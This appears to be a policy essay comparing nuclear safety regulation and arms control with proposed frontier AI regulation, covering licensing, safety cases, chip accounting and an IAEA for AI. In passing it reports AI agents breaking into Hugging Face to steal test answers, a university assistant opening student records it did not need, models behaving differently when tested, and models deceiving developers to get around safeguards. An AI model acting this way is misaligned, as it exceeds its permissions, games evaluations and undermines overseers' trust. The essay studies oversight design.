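A reactor's owner must show that it is safe before it can run, whereas under the House bill a model would stay available until officials had shown that it was dangerous. This difference matters most when there is little evidence either way, which is usually the case with a new model.

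A licence also has to cover something that stays much the same. Reactor designs change slowly, and owners need permission for important changes. An AI company may retrain a model every few months and give it new tools in between. The FRONTIER Act would leave officials to define a "substantial" modification. If their definition is too broad, they will spend their time reviewing trivial updates, but if it is too narrow, a company could gradually turn a model they had examined into a very different one.

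### The safety case

To get a licence, the developer would submit a safety case. A paper by Akash Wasil and colleagues, which Hatz covers, calls the underlying principle "affirmative safety", meaning that developers must show they are keeping certain risks below preset limits. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies had taken up part of the idea by late 2025, when the safety policies of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind mentioned safety cases.

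The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it isn't capable enough to do much harm. Researchers have written a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. But the argument fails once a model becomes good at hacking. The developer then has the much harder task of showing that its safeguards will stop criminals from misusing the model, or that the model won't attack anyone without being told to.

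Safety cases also have a weakness known to engineers in other industries. Touzet and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who thinks people who must argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A convincing argument can then hide failures that nobody considered. She would rather have them try to show that the system is unsafe. A regulator could give that job to people outside the company and reject the safety case if they succeeded. At present, developers usually judge their own safety cases, and nobody else has the power to reject them.

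### A limit on risk

The NRC aims to keep the frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. An AI regulator could similarly limit the yearly chance that a model contributes to a disaster of a given size.

Most existing thresholds for AI describe abilities instead. A company might promise stronger safeguards once a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, think this threshold identifies the right danger but is too vague to enforce consistently. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly criticizes words like "significantly" because they make a prediction hard to prove wrong.

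The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, but it sets no numerical limit on how likely a catastrophe may be. Instead, it requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with large enough expected benefits could therefore pass despite a sizeable chance of causing a disaster, and people who never used it would share the danger.

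A numerical limit would be more useful for accidents that kill dozens of people than for one that kills everybody. Suppose the limit were an average of one death a year. An accident that kills 50 people could then happen once in 50 years, but one that kills everybody could happen only once in about 8 billion years. Analysts could hope to gather evidence about the 50-year rate, but no test or calculation could show that a model met the 8-billion-year one.

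Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine estimates of risk with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. A fixed requirement for AI might be that computers used for dangerous tests have no physical connection to the internet. It is much harder to guarantee anything about the model itself, because its developers do not fully understand how it works.

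### Why the calculation is hard to transfer

Probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, is the hardest reactor safety tool to apply to AI. People designed the parts of a reactor, and hundreds of plants may have used the same kind of valve, which gives engineers a record of how often it fails. A frontier model has no such parts, because training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers together. Nobody can identify the numbers that make the model refuse a dangerous request and look up how often they fail.

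A developer can add separate parts around the model, such as filters that check requests and answers. Suppose each of three filters misses one harmful request in 100. If they fail independently, one harmful request in a million gets past all three. But if one harmful request in 1,000 uses a disguise that none of the filters detects, about one in 1,000 gets through, a thousand times as many. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence, though this is rarely justified. Checking the assumption soon takes a lot of work, because a risk model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that might be linked.

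Reactors have the same problem, as the fire at Browns Ferry showed, but engineers can walk through a plant and see which cables share a room. They are also guarding against accidents, whereas AI developers face people who will search for a disguise that works. For sabotage, nuclear regulators describe a force of attackers and require each plant to be able to defeat it, rather than relying on a failure rate. An AI regulator could similarly require a model's safeguards to withstand a team of experts with a set amount of time and money.

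Risk assessment also needs a list of the ways an accident could happen. The lists for reactors are incomplete, but most of the listed accidents lead to the same few results, such as overheated fuel and a leak of radioactive material. A general AI model can write software, advise a chemist and manage a company's accounts, and the harm it could do in each role depends on who is using it and how well other people have defended themselves. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no agreement even on which kind of diagram should represent the path from a model's abilities to a disaster. European guidance for developers calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them.

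Some researchers have started to quantify AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out a six-step method. In outline, analysts choose representative scenarios and divide each into stages. They estimate how often attackers would succeed without AI, then use test results and expert judgement to estimate how much AI would help the attackers at each stage. Finally, they combine the estimates and their uncertainties. Researchers have used this method to build nine models of cyberattacks, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

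That is real progress, but the numbers are much less reliable than those for a valve. Experts have to guess many of them, and the researchers have also tried using language models in place of human experts. Even the starting point, how well attackers would do without AI, is becoming harder to estimate as they adopt it for ordinary work. Databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped anyone find or exploit them.

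Finally, the safety evidence goes out of date. American reactors have been running for decades, so their owners can learn from thousands of reactor-years of experience. A new AI model has no operating record, and its predecessor's record may be misleading because the new model can do things the old one could not.

The total from an AI risk calculation is not yet reliable enough to decide whether to grant a licence, but the calculation can still be useful. Jackson and colleagues point out that building a risk model exposes assumptions and shows which stage of an attack is the bottleneck, even before anyone has filled in the numbers. A developer could use this to decide which safeguard to improve first, much as a reactor's owner might use a risk calculation to decide to move a generator uphill.

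### What 30,000 clean trials would show

AI developers have one advantage over reactor engineers. They can run a model thousands of times and count its failures, whereas nobody can test thousands of reactors until they fail.

Suppose a regulator wants to be 95 per cent confident that a model copies private files without permission in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials would be 0.9999^*n*. This falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 30,000, so the developer needs roughly 30,000 trials without a failure. If the model fails once, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in all. For a limit of 1 in a million, the developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure.

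The computing may be affordable, but somebody also has to check the results. If a person spent ten minutes on each of 30,000 trials, the work would take 5,000 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work. Another AI system could check them faster but would miss some failures too.

The result also holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Suppose 1 per cent of real tasks are of a kind that the testers didn't think of, and the model fails at one in 100 of these. That alone produces a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Attackers will look for such tasks. Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which was one of the problems that worried experts at the workshop. And if the developer changes the model in a way that might affect its behaviour, it has to start counting again.

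Even a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be far too high. If customers give a model a million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times daily. That might be acceptable if it books a meeting for the wrong hour, but not if it breaks into another company's network. Trials are therefore useful for regulating common failures that do limited harm, but they are a poor way to rule out a rare disaster.

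### Reporting failures and near misses

Incident reporting is much easier to transfer to AI, because a regulator can learn from a failure without knowing how to calculate its probability. August gives an example from her work as an auditor. A university's AI system for answering students' questions about the academic calendar and similar matters began opening students' personal records, which it did not need. Engineers there noticed this in the access logs and fixed it. The system had done nothing else with the data. No rule required an official record of the incident, so nobody made one. Outsiders know about it only because the university chose to hire an auditor.

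A near miss like this is a valuable warning because the next such failure may do harm, as happened at Three Mile Island. August finds that most organisations keep no records of near misses. The European Union's reporting duties would not have helped, since they cover only serious incidents in high-risk systems and do not take effect until December 2027.

August, an auditor, proposes that companies be required to register frontier models before deploying them, report incidents by a fixed legal deadline, and let independent auditors examine testing as well as finished products. She might gain business from the last requirement, but that does not make it a bad idea. But a reporting rule would have caught the university's near miss only if it applied to organisations that use AI, and not just to the companies that build frontier models.

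The FRONTIER Act would impose some similar requirements on AI. Large developers would have to register with the government, but not register each model. All frontier developers would have to report critical incidents, such as the theft of a model, a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards. Many near misses would not meet that definition. A Senate bill introduced in July, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, also aims to improve how the government tracks AI incidents and risks.

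Regulators need to decide in advance which events should be reported, as a paper by Alejandro Ortega in Hatz's review recommends. Otherwise they could receive more reports than they can study. August mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September 2026. In aviation, NASA has a system for handling reports on this scale. It has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976 and now receives around 100,000 a year. Pilots who report an honest mistake get some protection from penalties, and analysts look for patterns instead of investigating every case. A similar system for AI could run alongside a short legal deadline for reporting the most serious events.

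### Inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every American nuclear plant. An AI inspector would need access to a company's unreleased models, test results and internal records. Government researchers in Britain and the United States already test some models, but mostly by agreement with the developers.

The FRONTIER Act would require each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a private inspector licensed by the government. The inspectors could see uncensored records at any time and would have 72 hours to alert the government if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give outsiders far more access than they have now. But each developer would choose and pay its own inspector, who would have a reason not to upset a valuable customer. Under the bill, a congressional watchdog would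 therefore report each year on the inspectors' independence.

In a paper that Hatz reviews, Merlin Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies run the tests that matter most for safety, while private auditors under public supervision check a company's management and security. That seems better than leaving everything to inspectors whom developers pay. Other papers in the review want a single oversight body with deep technical expertise. Governments may struggle to match AI companies' salaries, but they need far fewer inspectors for AI than for nuclear power. The United States has more than 50 nuclear sites and only a handful of companies that build frontier models.

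Senators are also still disputing who should run the tests. Amy Klobuchar, one of three senators leading the talks, insists that developers must work with government experts to test their models, according to Stan.

### Who pays after a disaster

Nuclear liability law makes the plant's operator responsible for an accident, whoever was at fault, and requires insurance. In return, it limits how much the operator has to pay. Hatz describes Cristian Trout's proposal to use this system as a precedent for AI disasters. The FRONTIER Act has nothing similar. It would let the government fine developers up to $1 million a day for most violations and $10 million for ignoring an emergency order, but fines do not compensate victims.

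An AI model's operator is harder to identify than a reactor's. A developer may train the model, another company may build a product with it, and a customer may give the instruction that causes the harm. Making the developer liable would help victims, who would know whom to sue, but it would give the other two less reason to be careful. A law might therefore let the developer recover money from them if they had been reckless.

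Insurers also have almost no record of AI disasters from which to set a price. Congress dealt with the same problem for reactors in 1957 by adding government cover to private insurance and capping liability. The reactor owners' shared fund was added in 1975. If five AI companies had to split the $16 billion that American reactor owners together provide, each would owe $3.2 billion after a disaster. The largest could probably afford that, but a new competitor could not, so contributions would have to depend on a company's size or the risk its models posed. A shared fund would also give AI companies the same interest in each other's safety that reactor owners have.

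### Danger before release

A nuclear reactor cannot melt down until it has fuel, so a regulator can let a company finish building a plant before deciding whether to license it to operate. AI systems, however, have already caused incidents on other organisations' computers during testing, before their developers released them.

A licence that applied only to release would therefore come too late for some of the most important risks. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this, since emergency orders could stop a company from developing a model or using it internally. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, also wanted to add rules on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. August's demand for audits that cover testing addresses the same gap.

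The closest AI equivalent to loading fuel may be the first time a company lets a new model use the internet or work on the company's own systems. A regulator could require a licence for this step and grant it only after checking that the test environment is isolated and that someone can shut the model down. This licence would require less than one for release, because the developer would have to prove only that a failure during testing would stay inside the laboratory, not that the model was safe for every possible use.

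### Aircraft and medicines

Legislators could also model AI rules on those for aviation or medicines, which are strictly regulated too but differ from nuclear power in ways that matter for AI.

| | Reactors | Aircraft | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence of safety | Analysis of parts and possible accidents | Analysis of parts, with test flights | Trials on people, in stages | Tests of the whole model |
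| Can the makers explain failures from the design? | Usually | Usually | Often not | Rarely |
| How often the product changes | Rarely | Occasionally | Hardly ever | Every few weeks or months |
| Who is in most danger | Workers and neighbours | Passengers and crew | Patients | Users, and possibly everyone |

Aviation, the model Amodei prefers, is especially good at learning from failure. Independent investigators study each serious accident, and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type. That suits AI, because all copies of an AI model share the same faults. Aviation also shows what can go wrong when a manufacturer decides which changes are important. Boeing made some of the 737 MAX's flight-control software more powerful during development, and the officials who approved the aircraft did not fully understand the change. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. But aircraft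 makers also have to show that catastrophic failures will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and they do this largely by analysing parts, which AI developers can't do.

Medicines are the best fit of the three. Regulators approve many drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials show what the drugs do. A company needs permission before it first tests a drug on people, so regulation begins well before the drug goes on sale. Trials usually start with a few dozen volunteers and only later include thousands of patients. By the same arithmetic as in the AI example, if none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, regulators can be 95 per cent confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000. They therefore keep collecting reports after approval and can withdraw a drug if rare problems appear.

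An AI developer could test a model in stages, as drug developers do. It would first test the model in isolation, then let a small group use it under close observation, and then release it more widely if the results were good. Drug trials take years, and an AI model would be obsolete by then. But a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so each stage might take only weeks.

The comparison with drug regulation fails for the worst risks. Most dangerous drugs harm patients one at a time, which gives regulators a chance to notice the harm. A powerful AI model might cause a disaster the first time it failed, even in a small trial, so the early stages of testing would need something like a reactor's containment building. A company can also stop selling a drug, but it can't take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Releasing the weights would therefore have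 to be the last stage, and some models' weights should never be released.

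## Whether AI can be placed under international control

A national regulator has no power over a developer in another country. Governments had the same problem with the atomic bomb. After a bolder plan failed in 1946, they gradually built a system in which international inspectors track the materials needed to make a bomb. Most proposals for controlling AI internationally would adapt that system to track chips.

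### What nuclear inspectors count

Under the usual agreement with the IAEA, a country declares how much nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), inspectors check the declaration by taking measurements on site, comparing the buildings with their plans, and leaving cameras running between visits. The amount of material a plant held at the start, plus what came in, minus what went out, should equal the amount there now.

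The IAEA measures a shortfall against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a country would need to make one bomb, allowing for waste. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors aim to detect a loss in time for governments to react, within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium and within a year for low-enriched uranium.

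Sealed fuel rods are easy to count, but a plant that dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium is much harder to check. If such a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its instruments are accurate to 1 per cent, the error could be 80 kilograms, ten times what the IAEA calls a "significant quantity". Somebody could therefore remove enough for a bomb without the loss showing in the accounts. At these plants the IAEA has to rely heavily on cameras, seals and inspectors who are always on site.

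### The treaty and its failures

Most countries accept inspections because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-armed states. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets inspectors in. In return, it gets access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-armed states promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The five still have their weapons, which many other members resent. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built bombs.

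Countries that sell nuclear equipment also require export licences. They tightened their rules after India tested a bomb in 1974 made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

Until the 1990s, inspectors looked almost entirely at the sites that countries had declared. Iraq passed its inspections during the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up a stronger agreement, now in force in more than 140 countries, that makes it much easier for inspectors to visit undeclared sites and test surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Baker finds no known major failure of this stronger system, although only a few countries are known to have seriously tested such systems.

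Inspectors can report suspected violations, but other governments have to decide what to do about them. In 1992, inspectors found from samples that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused them access to two suspect sites, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency could then no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

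### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, proposed that a United Nations agency should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant, a much more ambitious plan than inspections. The agency would spread the plants among different countries so that none would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union instead of immediate punishment.

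Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal that June, told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that he had changed the plan by adding swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and removing the Soviet Union's power to veto that punishment. The Soviet Union would also have to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until later.

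Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, wrote that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its research. He objected that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating. The Soviet counterproposal was just as one-sided. It required the destruction of all atomic bombs within three months, when only the United States had any, and left each country to punish its own violators. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively killed the plan.

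Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed Soviet military secrets, and Stalin was already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials saw no need to compromise because they expected to be the only country with the bomb for years. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

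The same dispute over who goes first could easily prevent an agreement on AI. If China had to disclose all its data centres while the United States kept its lead in chips, China would have the same reason to refuse that Stalin had. Hatz reports an argument by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other, which gave them a shared interest in stopping the spread of weapons. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a shared belief that superintelligence threatens whoever builds it.

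This history is also somewhat encouraging. When the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, the most powerful weapon yet made, it officially offered to give the bomb up, though on unfair terms. A similar offer on AI would seem naive today, but the American offer also seemed naive until shortly before it was made.

### Chemicals and germs

Two later treaties show that arms control depends heavily on whether inspectors have something to count. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with its own inspection agency in The Hague. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors checked that they were destroyed. The United States destroyed the last of them in 2023. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical factories. The system has not stopped all cheating. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but the agency's investigators later concluded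 that the Syrian air force had kept using chemical weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Countries spent years negotiating inspections, but the United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001 because it thought inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

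That objection was partly about biology. A large chemical attack requires manufacturing and storing tonnes of material. A few germs in a vial can grow into a stockpile within weeks, so inspectors have no threshold quantity to track like the 8 kilograms used for plutonium. AI resembles both in part. Training a frontier model takes a large building full of chips, but anyone with a copy of the trained model can make more copies.

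### Chips as the countable material

Advanced chips are the best candidate for the role that uranium plays in nuclear regulation, because so few companies can make them. NVIDIA designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. If the governments that host these companies cooperated, they could record every new chip as it left the factory.

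Under a full system, chip makers and data centres would report what they sold and owned, inspectors would check those reports, and exporters would need a licence to send chips abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would use similar controls to halt dangerous advances while leaving today's AI applications available. Hatz describes a looser proposal, "Chips for Peace", which adapts the nuclear bargain. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and restrict non-members' access to chips.

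Inspectors would also need to define a significant quantity for chips. NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip since 2022, can do roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in a large training run, or about 3 × 10^21 over 90 days. Training a model with 10^26 operations in that time therefore takes around 32,000 chips. That is far more objects than a bomb needs, and each chip is a separate item with a serial number. In that respect, chips are easier to account for than dissolved plutonium.

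But the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, so an inspector also has to know how the owner is using them. Baker cites a method suggested by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, in which each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would keep records of its training, and inspectors would check whether the fingerprints on a sample of chips matched those records. If a banned project used 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). The method works only if the owner can't tamper with the fingerprints or swap the chips before the inspectors arrive.

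### The American rule on remote access

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries over the internet. A rule meant to stop this took effect on 19 November 2026, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the American rule on remote access to advanced chips. Anyone who exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide that much computing power have 90 days to get a licence. Officials also fear that traders in Indonesia, Malaysia,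 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand will pass the chips on, so exports to those countries now need a licence too, unless the customer is American-owned.

"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, which could perform about 10^25 operations in a year. The limit would therefore stop a Chinese company from openly renting tens of thousands of chips in one place. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, but a company might still rent fewer chips from each of many unconnected data centres. Training a single model across them would be slow, though researchers are trying to make it easier.

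This is a much weaker arrangement than nuclear safeguards. It depends largely on what sellers and data-centre owners know about their customers, and no international inspectors check what they report. China has made no commitments under it and gets nothing in return, so it has strong reason to look for a way around the rule and to build its own chips. The rule also formally removes a control that the US government announced in January 2025 but declined to enforce, on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that can't rent the chips to train a powerful model may therefore still be able to use a copy of one.

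### Hidden chips and copied models

Inspectors can find evidence of secret uranium enrichment by wiping a wall with a cotton cloth, because uranium particles spread and are easy to identify. Chips leave no such trace, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) cites reports that smugglers have already taken large numbers of NVIDIA chips into China despite export controls.

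Inspectors would have to look for other signs, such as power use and heat. 32,000 H100s draw about 45 megawatts with their servers and cooling, as much as nearly 40,000 American homes, and satellites can detect the heat they give off. A site that large is hard to hide from a rival's intelligence agencies, which have also given the IAEA many of its best leads. A site with 1,000 chips, though, could pass for an ordinary office building.

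Small errors in the count also matter. If the world had 10 million H100s and inspectors could account for 99 per cent of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough to train three models at once, each with 10^26 operations. Companies have already sold millions of chips without any international register, so the first count would probably miss more than 1 per cent. The gap would shrink over the years as old chips wore out, provided inspectors recorded all the new ones.

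Copying is harder to deal with. A model with a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a cheap portable drive. Hatz notes that nuclear control has no direct parallel to this risk, because nobody can copy a kilogram of plutonium. A thief still needs chips to run the model. Running one copy takes relatively few, but running a million copies to do research or attack networks takes a great many. Counting chips could help limit how widely people use a stolen model, but it would do little to stop a small group from using one to design a weapon.

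### How better algorithms weaken the count

The computing power needed for a given level of AI keeps falling because researchers find better ways to train models, whereas a bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did decades ago. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years (10^26 ÷ 6^2).

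The table shows how quickly a developer would need fewer H100s to match today's 10^26 model in 90 days. It uses both this estimate and the slower one that Carlsmith cites, in which the required computing power halves every eight months.

| Years from now | Operations, at sixfold a year | H100s | Operations, halving every eight months | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
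| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 25 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 500 |

On the faster estimate, a project that needs a large data centre now would fit in an office building in two years and a single room in four. It would need slightly more chips than the American rule's limit of 760 after two years, and far fewer after three. These are extrapolations, and progress could slow if developers had fewer chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. But even on the slower estimate, inspectors would be looking for a fairly small site after four years.

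Counting chips will eventually fail if the agreement is meant to keep a fixed ability, such as designing a new virus, out of everyone's reach. It can work for longer if the aim is to stop anyone from getting far ahead of everyone else, since the leading projects will probably still use the most chips.

### What Anthropic's figures do to thresholds

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US House of Representatives, uses 10^26 operations as its threshold. A law that relied on this threshold alone would already miss most of the models that one of the leading companies released in 2026.

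IT之家 reports that Anthropic has supported a lower threshold of 10^25 since June, even though McCandlish says this could bring more of the company's own models under regulation. He adds that 10^26 was too high to cover the Hugging Face incident. But lowering a threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 months of progress if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or a little over two years if the required computing power halves every eight months.

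*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov reasonably replied that "most" Claude models does not mean all of them, and that the strongest may well have used more. According to Our World in Data, the highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the computing power used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. But about half of those models, including many of the newest, have no published figure or estimate. Companies will have to report numbers they now mostly keep secret before anyone can enforce a threshold.

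The figures do not show that chips have become unimportant. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, or 1.4 per cent of that. Most of the rest presumably goes on serving customers, running experiments and training other models. A limit on all the computing power a company uses for research would therefore cover much more of what drives progress than a limit on any one training run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies divide their computing power and letting outside evaluators check, which would be a first step towards such a limit.

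Another option is to measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model, however few operations its training took, so better algorithms would not make the limit obsolete in the same way. But as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make a model much more dangerous without changing its pretraining loss. Inspectors would also have to work inside the company to measure the loss, which brings back the problem of secrets.

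### An IAEA for AI?

Most critics of an IAEA for AI start from the physical differences between AI and nuclear materials. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, writing for Chatham House in 2023, argued that controls on nuclear materials work because nobody can make a bomb without those materials, while AI is essentially software and spreads too easily to contain. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors measure things that experts on both sides can verify, whereas no accepted test can detect in advance that an AI system will do harm. Both points are strong objections to inspecting models for danger, but weaker objections to counting chips, which are physical objects.

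AI Frontiers also objects that having even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly note that a country that can already retaliate after any attack gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. This makes it harder for countries to agree to stop. It also makes cheating less serious, because a hidden project that produces a slightly better model gains only a slight advantage. Inspectors could then tolerate errors that would be unacceptable with plutonium. AI Frontiers admits that superintelligence, which most worries supporters of an agreement, might be an exception.

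*Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) argues that states will act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and what it consists of. In 2023 nobody had shown how AI could cause a catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 have made some of the ways it could happen easier to see. OpenAI agents, for instance, broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking, according to Fortune. This was far less serious than Hiroshima. But Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, warns in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* against the simple story that Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They took more than a decade to create the agency, and did so partly to promote nuclear technology and to lead in setting its rules.

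Röhrlich also disputes the idea that nuclear technology has a clear line between safe and dangerous uses. She finds that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where to draw it. In the 2015 agreement with Iran, for example, negotiators settled on an enrichment limit of 3.67 per cent, a number both sides could accept, although nothing changes in the uranium at that point. Diplomats could choose a limit for AI in the same way, so the lack of a natural one does not rule out international control. But an inspector could measure 3.67 per cent with an instrument, and it meant the same thing five years later. A limit of 10^26 operations for training a model is harder to check, and the same amount of computation can produce a more capable model as training methods improve.

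Backovsky and Bryson (2023), in *Going Nuclear?*, accept most of the critics' facts but consider the IAEA one of the most effective international organisations, despite its slow start and its failures. Hatz concludes that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. The comparison provides a vocabulary for discussing rivalry between states and a warning about plans like Baruch's, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't show that an IAEA for AI would work, and Hatz finds that most analyses of the idea stress its limits.

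Baker comes closest to answering the critics directly. He compares the likely difficulties of inspecting chips with those that nuclear negotiators overcame. Countries may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres need not cost more than nuclear inspections. But his optimism depends on engineers developing a secure and affordable way to check how people use chips without exposing their data. It also depends on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they can expand later, since the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. He wrote this in 2023, and neither preparation is complete.

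Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think a slowdown could begin without further engineering work. They propose that the United States and China each place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies, with access to code, internal messages and records of how the companies use their chips. Inspectors could look for a banned training run in the same records that managers use, and auditing chip makers' sales would help reveal hidden projects. The inspectors would learn many secrets, but Choussat and Khoja argue that spies can already steal most of them.

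This would probably work well at the companies that inspectors knew about. It would be riskier if either government had a hidden project, since what its inspectors learned abroad could help that project catch up. It would also require both governments to accept the kind of exposure that Stalin refused. Choussat and Khoja cite the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads in each other's countries for decades, but those inspectors could check a missile without learning how to build one. The inspections stopped in 2020, and the last treaty that provided for them expired in February 2026.

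### What would settle the question

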